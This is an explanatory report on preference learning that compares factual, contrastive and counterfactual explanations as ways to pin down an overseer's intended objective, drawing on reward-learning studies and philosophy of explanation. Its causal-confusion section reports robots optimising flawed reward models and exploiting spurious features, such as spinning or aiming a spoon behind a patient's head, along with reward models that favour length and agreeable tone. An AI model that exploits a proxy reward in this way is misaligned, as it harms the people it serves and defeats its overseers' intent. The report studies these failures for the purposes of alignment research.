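# Which Forms of Human Explanation Best Pin Down the Intended Objective

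## Why a choice alone leaves the objective ambiguous

Preference learning methods train AI systems from human choices. A person compares two behaviours or two answers and says which is better. The system uses many such comparisons to learn a rule that scores outcomes, and further training pushes its behaviour towards high scores. Developers use this approach for robots and chatbots, largely because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good.

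A choice does not show why the person made it, however. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. These choices fit "red is good" exactly as well as "large is good". If the system learns "red is good" and is then given a large blue box and a small red one, it reaches for the red one, which is too small.

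The person in this example is the overseer, whose wishes the AI system (the learner) should learn. The objective is what the overseer wants, written as a rule that scores outcomes (a reward function). Candidate objectives are those the learner still considers possible, and the ambiguity is how many of them remain, or how uncertain the learner is among them. Size and colour are features, which are properties of an outcome that an objective may value. Colour is a spurious feature here because it accompanies what the overseer wants in the training data, but the overseer does not want it for itself.

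### From comparisons to scores

Most preference learning rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of option A and r(B) for the score of option B. The probability that the overseer prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. So the formula allows for mistakes, and assigns them a higher probability when the scores are close.

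Training starts with a reward model, a learned function (usually a neural network) that predicts the overseer's scores. An algorithm adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the overseer's choices. The AI system then learns behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut for language models, skips the separate reward model but fits the same formula to the same comparisons.

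The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes no prediction, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. This is harmless because the order of the outcomes stays the same.

Reward models that explain an overseer's choice of a large red box over a small blue one equally well can disagree about other boxes. Suppose one model gives three points for being large and none for colour. The large red box then leads by three points, and the formula gives the overseer's choice a probability of 95%. A model with three points for red and none for size makes the same prediction. So does every model whose points for size and redness add up to three, including one with five points for size and minus two for redness, which would suit an overseer who dislikes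 red. A thousand more comparisons between large red boxes and small blue ones would not separate these models, because they would all assign the same probability to the whole record. But if the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, the size model favours the blue box by three points and the colour model favours the red box by three.

Information theory puts a number on this. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, the amount that settles a question between two equally likely possibilities. Bıyık and colleagues measure what a comparison contributes as a difference between two uncertainties:

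information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the objective)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer before asking, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the objective. Suppose the learner considers "large" and "red" equally likely to be the objective, and the better box is worth three points more under either one. Asking the overseer to choose again between a large red box and a small blue one yields zero bits, because knowing the objective would not improve the prediction. Asking about a large blue box and a small red one yields about 0.7 bits, and would yield a full bit if the overseer never made mistakes.

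To reduce this ambiguity, Bıyık and colleagues designed their method to ask about the pair with the highest expected information. It can only choose from pairs that someone can produce, and only with regard to differences that the learner represents. Boxes are easy to repaint, but written answers are harder to vary because their features occur together. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of work-related questions, which naturally draw replies in a formal tone. If topic and tone always occur together, no amount of such data can separate their effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers change one characteristic of a response and see whether the preference changes.

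An actual choice may also convey far less than its one bit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) presents a model in which the overseer's tendency to pick the better option depends on the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the overseer gives to it, plus a default leaning such as a liking for familiar formats. Votes may then split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that readers rarely notice. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as a small gap in score. Halving the overseer's attention roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to find out which answer is better. Xing also found a pattern in human votes from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena that no assignment of single scores can reproduce. The model predicts such a pattern, although disagreement among voters could also produce one.

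### Causal confusion

A reward model suffers from causal confusion when it relies on a spurious feature instead of the one that drove the overseer's choices. This can happen even when the two features are imperfectly correlated in training. The model performs well while the correlation holds and fails in tests where it no longer holds. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to provoke this error. In one, an agent must fetch a key, and most keys are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. Across their tasks, standard methods still often relied on the spurious feature.

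In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) were the first to study the problem systematically for learning from comparisons. They used three simulated robot tasks with known true objectives: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated behaviour of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert controller, and labelled pairs of behaviours according to the true objective. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on pairs left out of training. Then they trained one robot controller to maximise the reward model's scores and another to maximise the true ones.

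| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned scores | Success with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks the reward model gave the failing controller a higher score than the competent one (45.0 against 3.4 in reaching), so weak optimisation does not explain the poor success rates. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because the training data contained a slight correlation between high speed and high reward, which optimisation exploited far beyond anything in the comparisons.

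The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The true objective used the distance between the spoon and the mouth. But in nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model could fit them with the signed difference in position, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth. The overseer did care about the spoon's position relative to the mouth, so there can be ambiguity about how a feature affects the objective as well as about which features matter.

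Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved results in the reaching task, while simulated label errors made them worse. In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model could not observe the food. Larger reward models did not reliably help. The experiments involved no human participants and used networks that are tiny by present standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. They still show that a reward model can predict held-out comparisons almost perfectly and have the wrong objective.

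Hwang and colleagues later confirmed this in a simulation close to the box example. A robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training. Working from camera images, a reward model trained on comparisons alone ranked 83% of pairs correctly in the picking task. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 17%, well below chance. In the pulling task it fell from 100% to 5%. But when the model received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, accuracy in the pushing task fell only from 100% to 99%. When comparisons don't separate size from colour, which one the model learns depends on incidental features of the network and its inputs, so it sometimes learns the intended one by luck.

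One open question in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* is whether learning from human feedback would be certain to reach a good reward function if it ran forever. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that the answer is largely no when the kind of data stays the same. They analyse a simplified model in which scores are weighted sums of features and score gaps stay small. In this model, a spurious feature can gain weight because the preferred options have more of it on average, or because it varies together with a wanted feature and takes over part of that feature's weight. Both effects depend on the mix of cases in the data, not the number of comparisons, so more comparisons reduce the error from small samples but not the error from spurious features.

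Moya and colleagues then tested a language model that recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and similar details were only correlated with the better hotel in training. Accuracy was 92% on familiar data, 74% when the correlation disappeared and 64% when it reversed. The researchers then added ties to the training data, which are pairs of about equally good hotels that differ strongly in the irrelevant details, with the winner assigned at random. This raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to 87%. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a one-billion-parameter model, found that well-chosen ties work better than random ones. Under reversed correlations, 500 well-chosen ties gave 92% accuracy, compared with 75% for 500 random ones. In both studies the researchers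 built the ties from details they already knew to be irrelevant, so the extra knowledge came from outside the overseer's choices.

In ordinary chatbot training, nobody has a complete list of the irrelevant details. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that reward models for language models often rely on response length and an overly agreeable tone. Developers commonly penalise such features one at a time. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter but also overconfident, and it became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Of the 30 published remedies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none came with the evidence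 needed to show that it had removed a bias without moving the pressure to another feature.

### Three ways to explain a choice

The overseer in the box case knows which feature matters and could say so in a sentence. That sentence can take several forms.

In a factual explanation, the overseer says what mattered about the chosen option and names no alternative, as in "I chose this box because it is large." In a contrastive explanation, the overseer explains choosing one option rather than another by citing a difference between them, as in "I chose this box rather than that one because this one is larger." The alternative, here the small blue box, is called the foil. In a counterfactual explanation, the overseer says what change to the case would, or would not, have changed the verdict, for example "I would still have chosen the large box if it had been blue."

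Each of these sentences gives the learner information that the choice did not. They differ in what they mention and in whether the overseer must pick out a property, compare two options or imagine a case that did not occur. An explanation can also lead the learner to rule out the overseer's objective, either because the overseer is mistaken about the reason or because the learner reads more into the sentence than the overseer meant. The question is therefore which form removes the most ambiguity, per sentence and per minute of the overseer's effort, without ruling out that objective.

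## What philosophers mean by contrastive and counterfactual explanation

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel retells a story in which a priest asks the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. That answer would satisfy a thief who wonders why Sutton robs banks rather than shops, but the priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly. Sutton and the priest have different foils in mind, so Sutton's answer is true but doesn't address the priest's question.

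An overseer who explains a choice by saying "because it is large" can be misunderstood in the same way. Size may be why the overseer chose this box rather than a smaller one, but it need not be why they chose a box rather than a basket. A listener who assumes the wrong foil can draw a false conclusion even though the explanation is true.

### The parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) divides a why-question into three parts. The topic is the statement that needs explaining, such as "Adam ate the apple". The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation fixes what sort of answer counts, for instance a mechanism or a purpose. Hunger explains why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he ate the apple rather than a pear. The relevance relation can matter even when the contrast is clear. One person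 may say that blood circulates because the heart pumps it, while another may say that it circulates because the tissues need oxygen.

Someone who says "P rather than the other members of X, because A" makes four claims: P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A stands in the relevance relation to P and X. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen set no limits on the relevance relation, so almost any truth could explain any other. Van Fraassen's analysis shows what a why-question leaves unspecified, but it does not separate good answers from bad ones.

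Germund Hesslow addressed part of that problem in 1988 by asking why people pick out one cause among many. A barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette. The fire also needed oxygen, but nobody cites oxygen as the explanation. Hesslow argued that people compare the barn with other cases, such as the same barn on other days. Oxygen was present on those days too, and the cigarette was not, so only the cigarette accounts for the difference. If they compared the barn with barns in an oxygen-free atmosphere, oxygen would be the explanation.

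People therefore leave out of their explanations whatever the compared cases share, even if it is essential. If both boxes have a lid, an overseer who needs a lid will not mention it. A listener who concluded from this that lids are irrelevant would be wrong, just as it would be wrong to conclude that fires do not need oxygen because people explaining a fire usually don't mention it.

Some foils make no sense, as in "Why is two plus two four rather than London being in Asia?" Kareem Khalifa proposes in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* that a foil must be something one could reasonably have expected in the circumstances. Copernicus's critics asked why the stars look fixed rather than shifting over the year, because a moving Earth should make them appear to shift. Copernicus replied that the stars are much farther away than people had assumed. So the choice of foil depends on what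 people already believe, and an overseer and an AI system may not share those beliefs.

### Three models of "why this rather than that"

Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. They disagree about what an explanation must cite to account for why the fact occurred rather than the foil.

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "P rather than Q" means no more than "P and not Q". This suggests an exclusion model, in which a speaker explains the fact on its own and then points out that the fact ruled out the foil.

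In David Lewis's model (1986), an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. His example is why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains this, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places and the same wish would have helped bring him to Oxford.

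Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* proposes a third model. Under his difference condition, an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment. If two cases share every possible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, an investigator may infer that it is a cause. Lipton uses the same comparison to explain an effect whose causes the speaker already knows.

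Lipton's main test case is paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith contracted paresis and Jones did not. The table applies the three models to this and other examples of his.

| Cited cause and contrast | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion model | Lewis's model | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had none: why Smith rather than Jones got paresis | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
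| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had it too: same contrast | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent none: why Monash rather than Oxford | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford also sent one: same contrast | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rising temperature: why the mercury rose rather than fell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The exclusion model fails for Smith and Jones because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. Fact and foil are compatible here, meaning both could have happened. The model also fails when they are incompatible, because it makes the identity of the foil irrelevant. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs unusually well. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams, who also specialises in high-altitude races. On the exclusion model, anything that explains Johnson's victory explains equally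 well why he beat each of the other runners.

Lewis's model handles the runners correctly but is too permissive elsewhere. Smith's syphilis could never have caused Jones's paresis, so it passes Lewis's test for explaining why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, even when Jones had syphilis too. Applying the test to types of cause instead of particular causes would exclude this case, but it would also exclude good explanations. If only Monash invited Lewis, the invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, yet it would fail the revised test because an invitation is the type of thing that would have brought him to Oxford.

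The difference condition gets all of these cases right, but Lipton lists several questions it leaves open. One is what counts as a counterpart. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. Another is how broadly to describe the type of cause that must be missing. It is also unclear whether the absence of such a cause is enough, or whether the missing event must be one that would have caused the foil. The thermometer example has no second case to compare, only a single column of mercury that might have fallen.

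The hardest question for preference learning is what an explanation should cite when the options differ in several ways, as they nearly always do. The large red box and the small blue box differ in size and colour. The difference condition rules out colour as an explanation if colour did not influence the choice. But only someone who already knows what influenced the choice can apply the condition this way, and the learner does not. If the overseer likes both large boxes and red ones, the condition does not settle whether a speaker must cite both differences or may cite only one.

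One difference between two options can count in favour of the chosen one while another counts against it. An overseer whose values match the earlier reward model, which gives five points for size and minus two for redness, chooses the large red box because of its size and in spite of its colour. "I chose this one because it is larger" is then true and meets the difference condition. It is just as true of an overseer who gives three points for size and none for colour. The explanation does not distinguish these two overseers, although only the first would rate a large red box below a large blue one.

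Computer scientists who want programs to generate contrastive explanations have to settle such matters with definitions. In *Rethinking Explanations*, Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) adapt the difference condition to databases of logical facts and rules. In their example, a company hires Alice, who is qualified and publishes on machine learning, but not Bob, who is equally qualified and publishes on pure mathematics. The rules would also have made Bob eligible if he had worked in machine learning without publishing on it. Mahmood and colleagues look for explanations of the fact and the foil that share features, so that the remaining difference stands out. They also compare several criteria for preferring one explanation over another, which are needed because, as Lipton argued, naming a foil does not by itself single out one answer.

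### How a foil stands in for a counterfactual

Lipton argues that someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones got paresis is often asking what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well. The person may have no interest in Jones, but nobody can observe a Smith who stayed well, so Jones is the nearest available substitute. Similarly, an untreated patient in a medical trial stands in for what the treated patient would have been like without the treatment.

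The question about Smith is a backward counterfactual, in which we suppose a different outcome and ask what would have been different earlier. In a forward counterfactual, we suppose a different cause and ask what would have followed. Forward counterfactuals often have clear answers. If nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. But if the match had not lit, perhaps nobody would have struck it, or perhaps it would have been wet. An outcome can fail to occur in many ways, and a backward counterfactual does not specify which to consider.

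Lewis resolved this vagueness by holding the past fixed. On his standard reading, if the present had been different, the past would have been the same until a small "miracle" broke the actual laws of nature. Lipton finds it incredible that the laws of nature would have been different if someone had not read his article. He also points out that Lewis's model of contrastive explanation requires the past to vary. To judge whether the wish to be among friends would have taken Lewis to Oxford, we have to imagine him writing different letters and booking different tickets.

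Lipton instead uses the foil to reduce the vagueness in two ways. First, the foil focuses the question on one way in which the fact could have failed to occur. "If Johnson had lost to Christie" is easier to think about than "if Johnson had lost". Second, it holds fixed whatever the two cases have in common, even if the questioner doesn't know all the similarities. If someone asks why India had a famine this year rather than last year, and the country lacked food reserves in both years, the lack of reserves is held fixed and the drought explains the famine. If the comparison is with other countries that had the same drought, the drought is held fixed and the lack of reserves explains the famine.

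Contrastive explanations are useful for repairs. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of sufficient causes would include many that the engine needs to run, and removing one of those could stop the car. An explanation of why the car smokes rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the part that needs fixing.

In the box example, using the small blue box as the contrast holds fixed everything the boxes share, such as their material, even if neither the overseer nor the learner has thought about it. The boxes still differ in size and colour, so the overseer has to say which matters.

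In this report, a counterfactual explanation runs forward, from a change in the situation to the overseer's choice. An example is "I would still have chosen the large box if it had been blue." Because it specifies the change, it avoids the vagueness of asking what would have been different if the overseer had chosen otherwise. It is still somewhat vague, because it leaves open what else would change with the colour. If blue boxes usually come from a less reliable maker, the listener has to assume that this one would not.

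The overseer also has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to talk about. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, give the example of milk that went off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody explains sour milk by her failure to do so. Lavelle and colleagues doubt that adding a condition, such as that the missing event must be one people normally expect, would capture every case. They hold that an absence explains an outcome when it makes the difference between the fact and the foil that the questioner has in mind.

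So a counterfactual can be true without explaining anything. It may still inform a learner, because any reliable report of how the verdict would change can rule out candidate objectives. But the overseer could produce endless reports of this kind, and most would rule out only objectives nobody had considered. A foil helps the overseer pick out the changes worth mentioning.

The computer scientist Tim Miller has formalised the distinction between a foil that never happened and a second case that did. He uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations that state how each variable depends on others, together with a context that sets the background conditions. The question "why P rather than Q?" involves one context, in which P is true and Q is not, so the explainer has to find changes under which Q would have been true. The question "why P here but Q there?" involves two contexts,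 with P true in one and Q in the other, so the explainer can directly compare the causes of two real outcomes. In both cases, the explanation pairs a cause of P with a different value that the same variable takes, or would take, in the case of Q.

An overseer's comparison has elements of both. The two boxes are real, so the learner can easily measure and list their differences. But the overseer made only one choice, and the choice of the small blue box is hypothetical, so the learner needs a counterfactual to find out which of those differences would have reversed the choice.

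### Whether every explanation has a foil

Contrastivists hold that every explanation has a foil, whether or not anyone states it. Their main evidence is that plain why-questions are ambiguous. Yafeng Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* gives the example of asking why a sample of copper burned green. The question might be why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned rather than not burning, or why this sample burned green rather than another. Each version needs its own answer, so contrastivists conclude that the question isn't definite until someone supplies the foil.

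Their opponents try to reduce contrasts to plain explanations. Temple proposes explaining P and why Q did not happen. David-Hillel Ruben proposes explaining P and how it prevented Q. Christopher Hitchcock proposes explaining P on the assumption that either P or Q would happen. Shan finds none of these fully satisfactory. Temple's proposal would be met by saying that Donald Trump became US president in 2016 because he won a majority of the electoral votes, and that Hillary Clinton did not because only one person could win. But someone who asks why Trump won rather than Clinton wants to know why the majority went to him. Ruben's proposal fails for Smith and Jones, where the fact did not prevent the foil. Hitchcock's works better, but contrastivists can accept it, since the assumption that either P or Q would happen serves as a foil.

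In another of Lipton's examples, from his book *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he went to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it does not explain why he went out. If so, explaining a contrast can be easier than explaining the fact, and it cannot consist of explaining the fact and then adding something. Similarly, in preference learning, an overseer who must choose between two bad answers can explain why one is less bad, but this gives the learner no reason to think that it is good.

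Critics of contrastivism point to questions that seem to have no foil. Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argue that someone may want to know what makes a flame green without wondering why it is not red. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is the absence of a green flame, but critics object that this adds nothing to the question and serves only to defend the theory. Michael Strevens also argues that explaining P rather than not-P would require an account of why not-P failed to occur, which an ordinary explanation of P does not need. Shan notes that contrastivists can avoid this argument by choosing a foil other than not-P, though they must then show that one is always available.

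One compromise treats contrastive explanations as fragments of a full explanation, which would list everything that made the difference between what happened and each possible alternative. Shan objects that nobody ever gives such an explanation, so the compromise leaves no actual examples of non-contrastive explanation. Petri Ylikoski makes the more modest claim that people can usefully analyse anything they want to explain as a contrast. He also requires the fact and the foil to be mutually exclusive, so Smith's falling ill would contrast with his staying well, not with Jones's health.

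This dispute matters little to someone trying to learn an objective. Suppose a flagpole is 12 metres tall because the tallest tree at the timber merchant's was 12 metres. As Lavelle and colleagues observe, this explains why the pole is not taller, but not why it is not shorter. A factual explanation such as "because it is large" can be incomplete in the same way. The listener has to work out which alternatives it covers, whether it has a hidden foil or is a fragment of a longer answer.

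### Causes of a choice and reasons for it

Smith did not choose his illness, so we can ask only what caused it. When someone makes a choice, we can also ask what reasons favoured it. The causes are whatever produced the choice, which may include habit, tiredness or the position of a button on the screen. The reasons are the considerations that make one option better than another. A consideration can be both a cause and a reason, as size is when the overseer picks the large box because the toys will fit. But if the overseer picks a box because it happened to be nearer, its nearness meets the difference condition without being part of the objective.

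Khalifa draws a related distinction between excuses and justifications. If John leaves the dishes unwashed and says he had a busy week, he is offering an excuse, which denies that he was fully responsible. If he says he and his roommates agreed that he would wash up every other week, he is offering a justification, which shows that he was entitled to leave the dishes. A learner should give an overseer's choice less weight if the overseer excuses it by saying "I was in a hurry when I picked that answer". If the overseer instead justifies it by saying "that answer gives the correct dose", the learner should give more weight to correct doses. Khalifa treats explanations in general as accounts of this kind, which people give in reply to a real or possible objection. If that is right, an overseer may favour reasons that sound respectable.

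Reasons for action may also depend on a contrast. In Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example, a friend's birthday is a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than no cake, but not rather than a lemon cake. Justin Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, argues that all reasons work this way. On this view, a fact is a reason for an action only relative to a set of alternatives, which the context has to supply if nobody states them.

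Snedegar argues for this by trying to explain "a reason for A rather than B" without contrasts. One reading is that the phrase means a stronger reason for A than for B. Snedegar objects that this would give "rather than" a special meaning for reasons alone, since it ordinarily means something like "and not", as in "Bob went to the store rather than to the gym". Two other readings keep the ordinary meaning, and Snedegar tests them on the case of a person who does not want to arrive exhausted at a campus twenty miles away. The distance is a reason to drive rather than cycle, and also to cycle rather than run.

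- If "a reason for A rather than B" means "a reason for A and not a reason for B", the distance both is and is not a reason to cycle, which is a contradiction.
- If it means "a reason for A and a reason against B", the distance is both a reason to cycle and a reason not to.

The last reading does not lead to a contradiction, because a fact can count both for and against the same action when two desires are at stake. For example, a restaurant's low prices may suit someone's budget but also make that person distrust the food. In the campus example, however, the only desire is to avoid exhaustion, and it is hard to see how that desire could make the same distance count both for and against cycling. A contrastivist avoids this problem by treating the distance as a reason to cycle rather than run, but not as a reason to cycle rather than drive.

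This argument is compatible with giving each outcome a score. Snedegar's objection to comparing strengths concerns the ordinary meaning of words, and scores for tiredness can easily represent the case itself, with driving best, cycling worse and running worst. Snedegar distinguishes a shallow contrastivism, on which talk about reasons is contrastive but each fact favours each action to some fixed degree, from a deep one, on which the relation between reasons and actions has no non-contrastive basis. Reward models fit the shallow version. The deep version could cause problems for them, because no single set of scores could represent an overseer who has more reason for A than for B and more for B than for C, but not more for A than for C. Hallvard Lillehammer (2017), in *Contrastive Reasons*, a review of Snedegar's later book of that name, notes that the contrastive view could explain how someone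 might have such reasons.

In the book, Snedegar ties reasons to aims, which may be desires or values. A fact is a reason for A, relative to a set of alternatives, when it explains why A promotes some aim better than any other alternative in the set. Lillehammer objects that the account does not make clear what these aims are and gives no way to weigh them against each other. It may also be circular, if people can identify the relevant aims only by knowing which reasons and alternatives are relevant. And some reasons seem to concern respecting a value instead of promoting it. Someone may keep a promise out of respect for the person they promised, without trying to increase the number of promises kept. Snedegar answers that alternatives can also do better or worse at respecting a value. Lillehammer replies that someone who deliberates only about promoting values may overlook other genuine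 reasons.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* lists two general challenges for contrastive views: how to set the contrast class, and how to draw inferences from one context to another. A learner faces the second challenge too. If size is a reason to choose a large red box rather than a small blue one, the learner must work out whether it is also a reason to choose a huge box rather than a large one. Snedegar's account allows such inferences because the aims stay the same when the alternatives change. If the aim is to store the toys, extra size stops mattering once they fit. A learner can infer this from "because the toys will fit in it and not in that one", but not from "because it is larger than that one".

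## The case for factual explanations

An overseer who says "I chose this box because it is large" only has to find the property that mattered. They don't need to pick another box as a foil and work out how it differs, or imagine a box that isn't there.

A factual explanation can also include things that a contrastive one leaves out. An overseer explaining why they prefer one box to another will not mention a lid that both have. Comparing the two boxes can't reveal that the overseer needs a lid either, because any points for a lid cancel out. The factual explanation "It has a lid, and I need one" gives the learner this information.

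A factual explanation can also apply to cases very different from the pair being compared. "The toys have to fit" applies equally to a crate or a suitcase that the learner has never seen. Developers rely on this when they train language models on written principles, which state what matters without referring to any particular pair of answers.

### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares telling a learner what to do with telling it what is good. The learner picks mushrooms, which come in nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. A mushroom's value is the sum of its features' values: +2 for green, −2 for blue, +1 for spotted, −1 for striped, and 0 for red or solid. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and the learner takes one mushroom. This is a contextual bandit, a series of choices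 in which the options vary and no choice affects later ones.

A speaker knows how much each mushroom feature is worth and may say one sentence to a learner. The speaker can give an instruction that names a mushroom, such as "take the spotted red one". A learner that follows it literally takes that mushroom wherever it grows, which is in one patch out of three, and picks at random elsewhere. The speaker can instead give a description, such as "green is worth +2", which states the value of one feature. A learner that takes this literally rules out every candidate objective that contradicts it. With six features and five possible values for each, one description cuts the candidate objectives from 15,625 to 3,125. That removes about 2.3 bits of ambiguity, while a choice between two options removes at most one bit.

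Which sentence serves the learner better depends on how long it must manage alone. Sumers and colleagues write H for the number of patches the learner will visit after hearing the sentence, and score the sentence as

usefulness = (1/H) × reward in the patch in view + (1 − 1/H) × average reward across all patches

When the horizon H is 1, only the patch in view matters, and an instruction can always pick out the best mushroom there. As H grows, descriptions become more useful than instructions. In one simulated case, the best mushroom in view is the spotted red one. A speaker with a short horizon directs the learner to it, one with a longer horizon warns that blue is bad, and one with a long enough horizon says that green is good. This case is the strongest support for explaining without a foil, because the most useful statement is about a feature that does not distinguish the mushrooms in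 view.

Sumers and colleagues tested whether people talk this way by asking online participants to guide tourists who would visit the patch in view and then zero, one or three unseen patches. The 99 participants who passed the checks chose 2,772 messages from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting only the patch in view and descriptions for tourists who would also visit unseen patches. Their descriptions were almost always true, even where the speaker model predicted exaggeration, such as saying that spotted was worth +2.

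The researchers then fed these messages to simulated learners. One took every message literally, while another was pragmatic, meaning that it inferred what values would have led a helpful speaker to choose that message. The literal learner earned 0.79 points per future patch and the best pragmatic one 0.94, out of a possible 1.75. Pragmatic reasoning raised the score by 0.42 points for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions, because the pragmatic learner allowed for exaggerations that people rarely made. Descriptions therefore worked well when taken literally, while instructions needed interpretation. Obeying instructions literally also hurt later performance, because 57% of them named a mushroom that was not the best of the nine, and a learner bound by one kept taking that mushroom after its own experience had pointed to a better one.

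The experiment overstates the value of descriptions in one respect, because participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. They had passed a quiz on the mushroom values and could look them up at any time. They were also teaching rather than explaining a choice. Someone who explains why they took the spotted red mushroom will say "because it is spotted", and "green is good" would be an odd answer. Descriptions that the overseer volunteers therefore have the longest reach, and an explanation of one particular choice has only part of that reach.

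### Marking the moments that mattered

Naming the features that matter is hard when they are unfamiliar, and a robot's state may be a long list of joint angles and sensor readings that means little to most people. To avoid this problem, Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, has the overseer watch two short clips of a simulated robot, say which is better, and mark the time steps in both clips that mattered for the decision. Karalus calls these marks factual explanations.

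The reward model then has to rely on the marked steps. To find out which steps it relies on, Karalus computes a saliency map, which measures how much the model's score would change if its inputs changed slightly. The calculation adds a little random noise to the clip 16 times and averages the results, which makes the map more stable. It then drops the plus and minus signs and adds up the values within each time step, so that every step has a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a sum of three penalties, or losses:

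total loss = preference loss + 0.25 × annotation loss + 0.23 × structural loss

- The preference loss is high when the reward model gives the overseer's choices a low probability under the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The annotation loss is high when the saliency map disagrees with the overseer's marks.
- The structural loss is the total amount of saliency. It favours models that rely on few steps, since people usually mark only a few.

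Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots called Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a budget of 700 comparisons and ten training runs for each condition. The baseline was PEBBLE, an established method that learns from the comparisons alone. A program chose the clip with the higher true score, and the marks came from a saliency map of a controller already trained on the task, so no people took part.

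When the simulated overseer made no mistakes, all three robots had higher average performance during training with marks. The difference was conclusive only for Hopper, since the confidence intervals overlapped for the other two. Both methods eventually reached the same score. Karalus also simulated five kinds of imperfect overseer, and the marks either sped up learning or made no clear difference.

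These results show a modest gain in speed, but not that marks can settle an objective that comparisons leave ambiguous, because the baseline eventually caught up and the tasks contained no planted spurious feature. The simulated marks may also be unrealistically good, since they record what an expert controller responds to, and a person watching a clip may not notice the same moments.

### Where to look, but not what was good

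A mark shows where the evidence is but not what was good about it. Karalus's method drops the signs, so a stumble and a fine stride can receive the same mark, and the learner has to work out from the comparison which of them helped. The mark also does not show which of the many features present at that moment mattered. If an overseer points at the large red box, the pointing alone does not show whether its size, its colour or both mattered.

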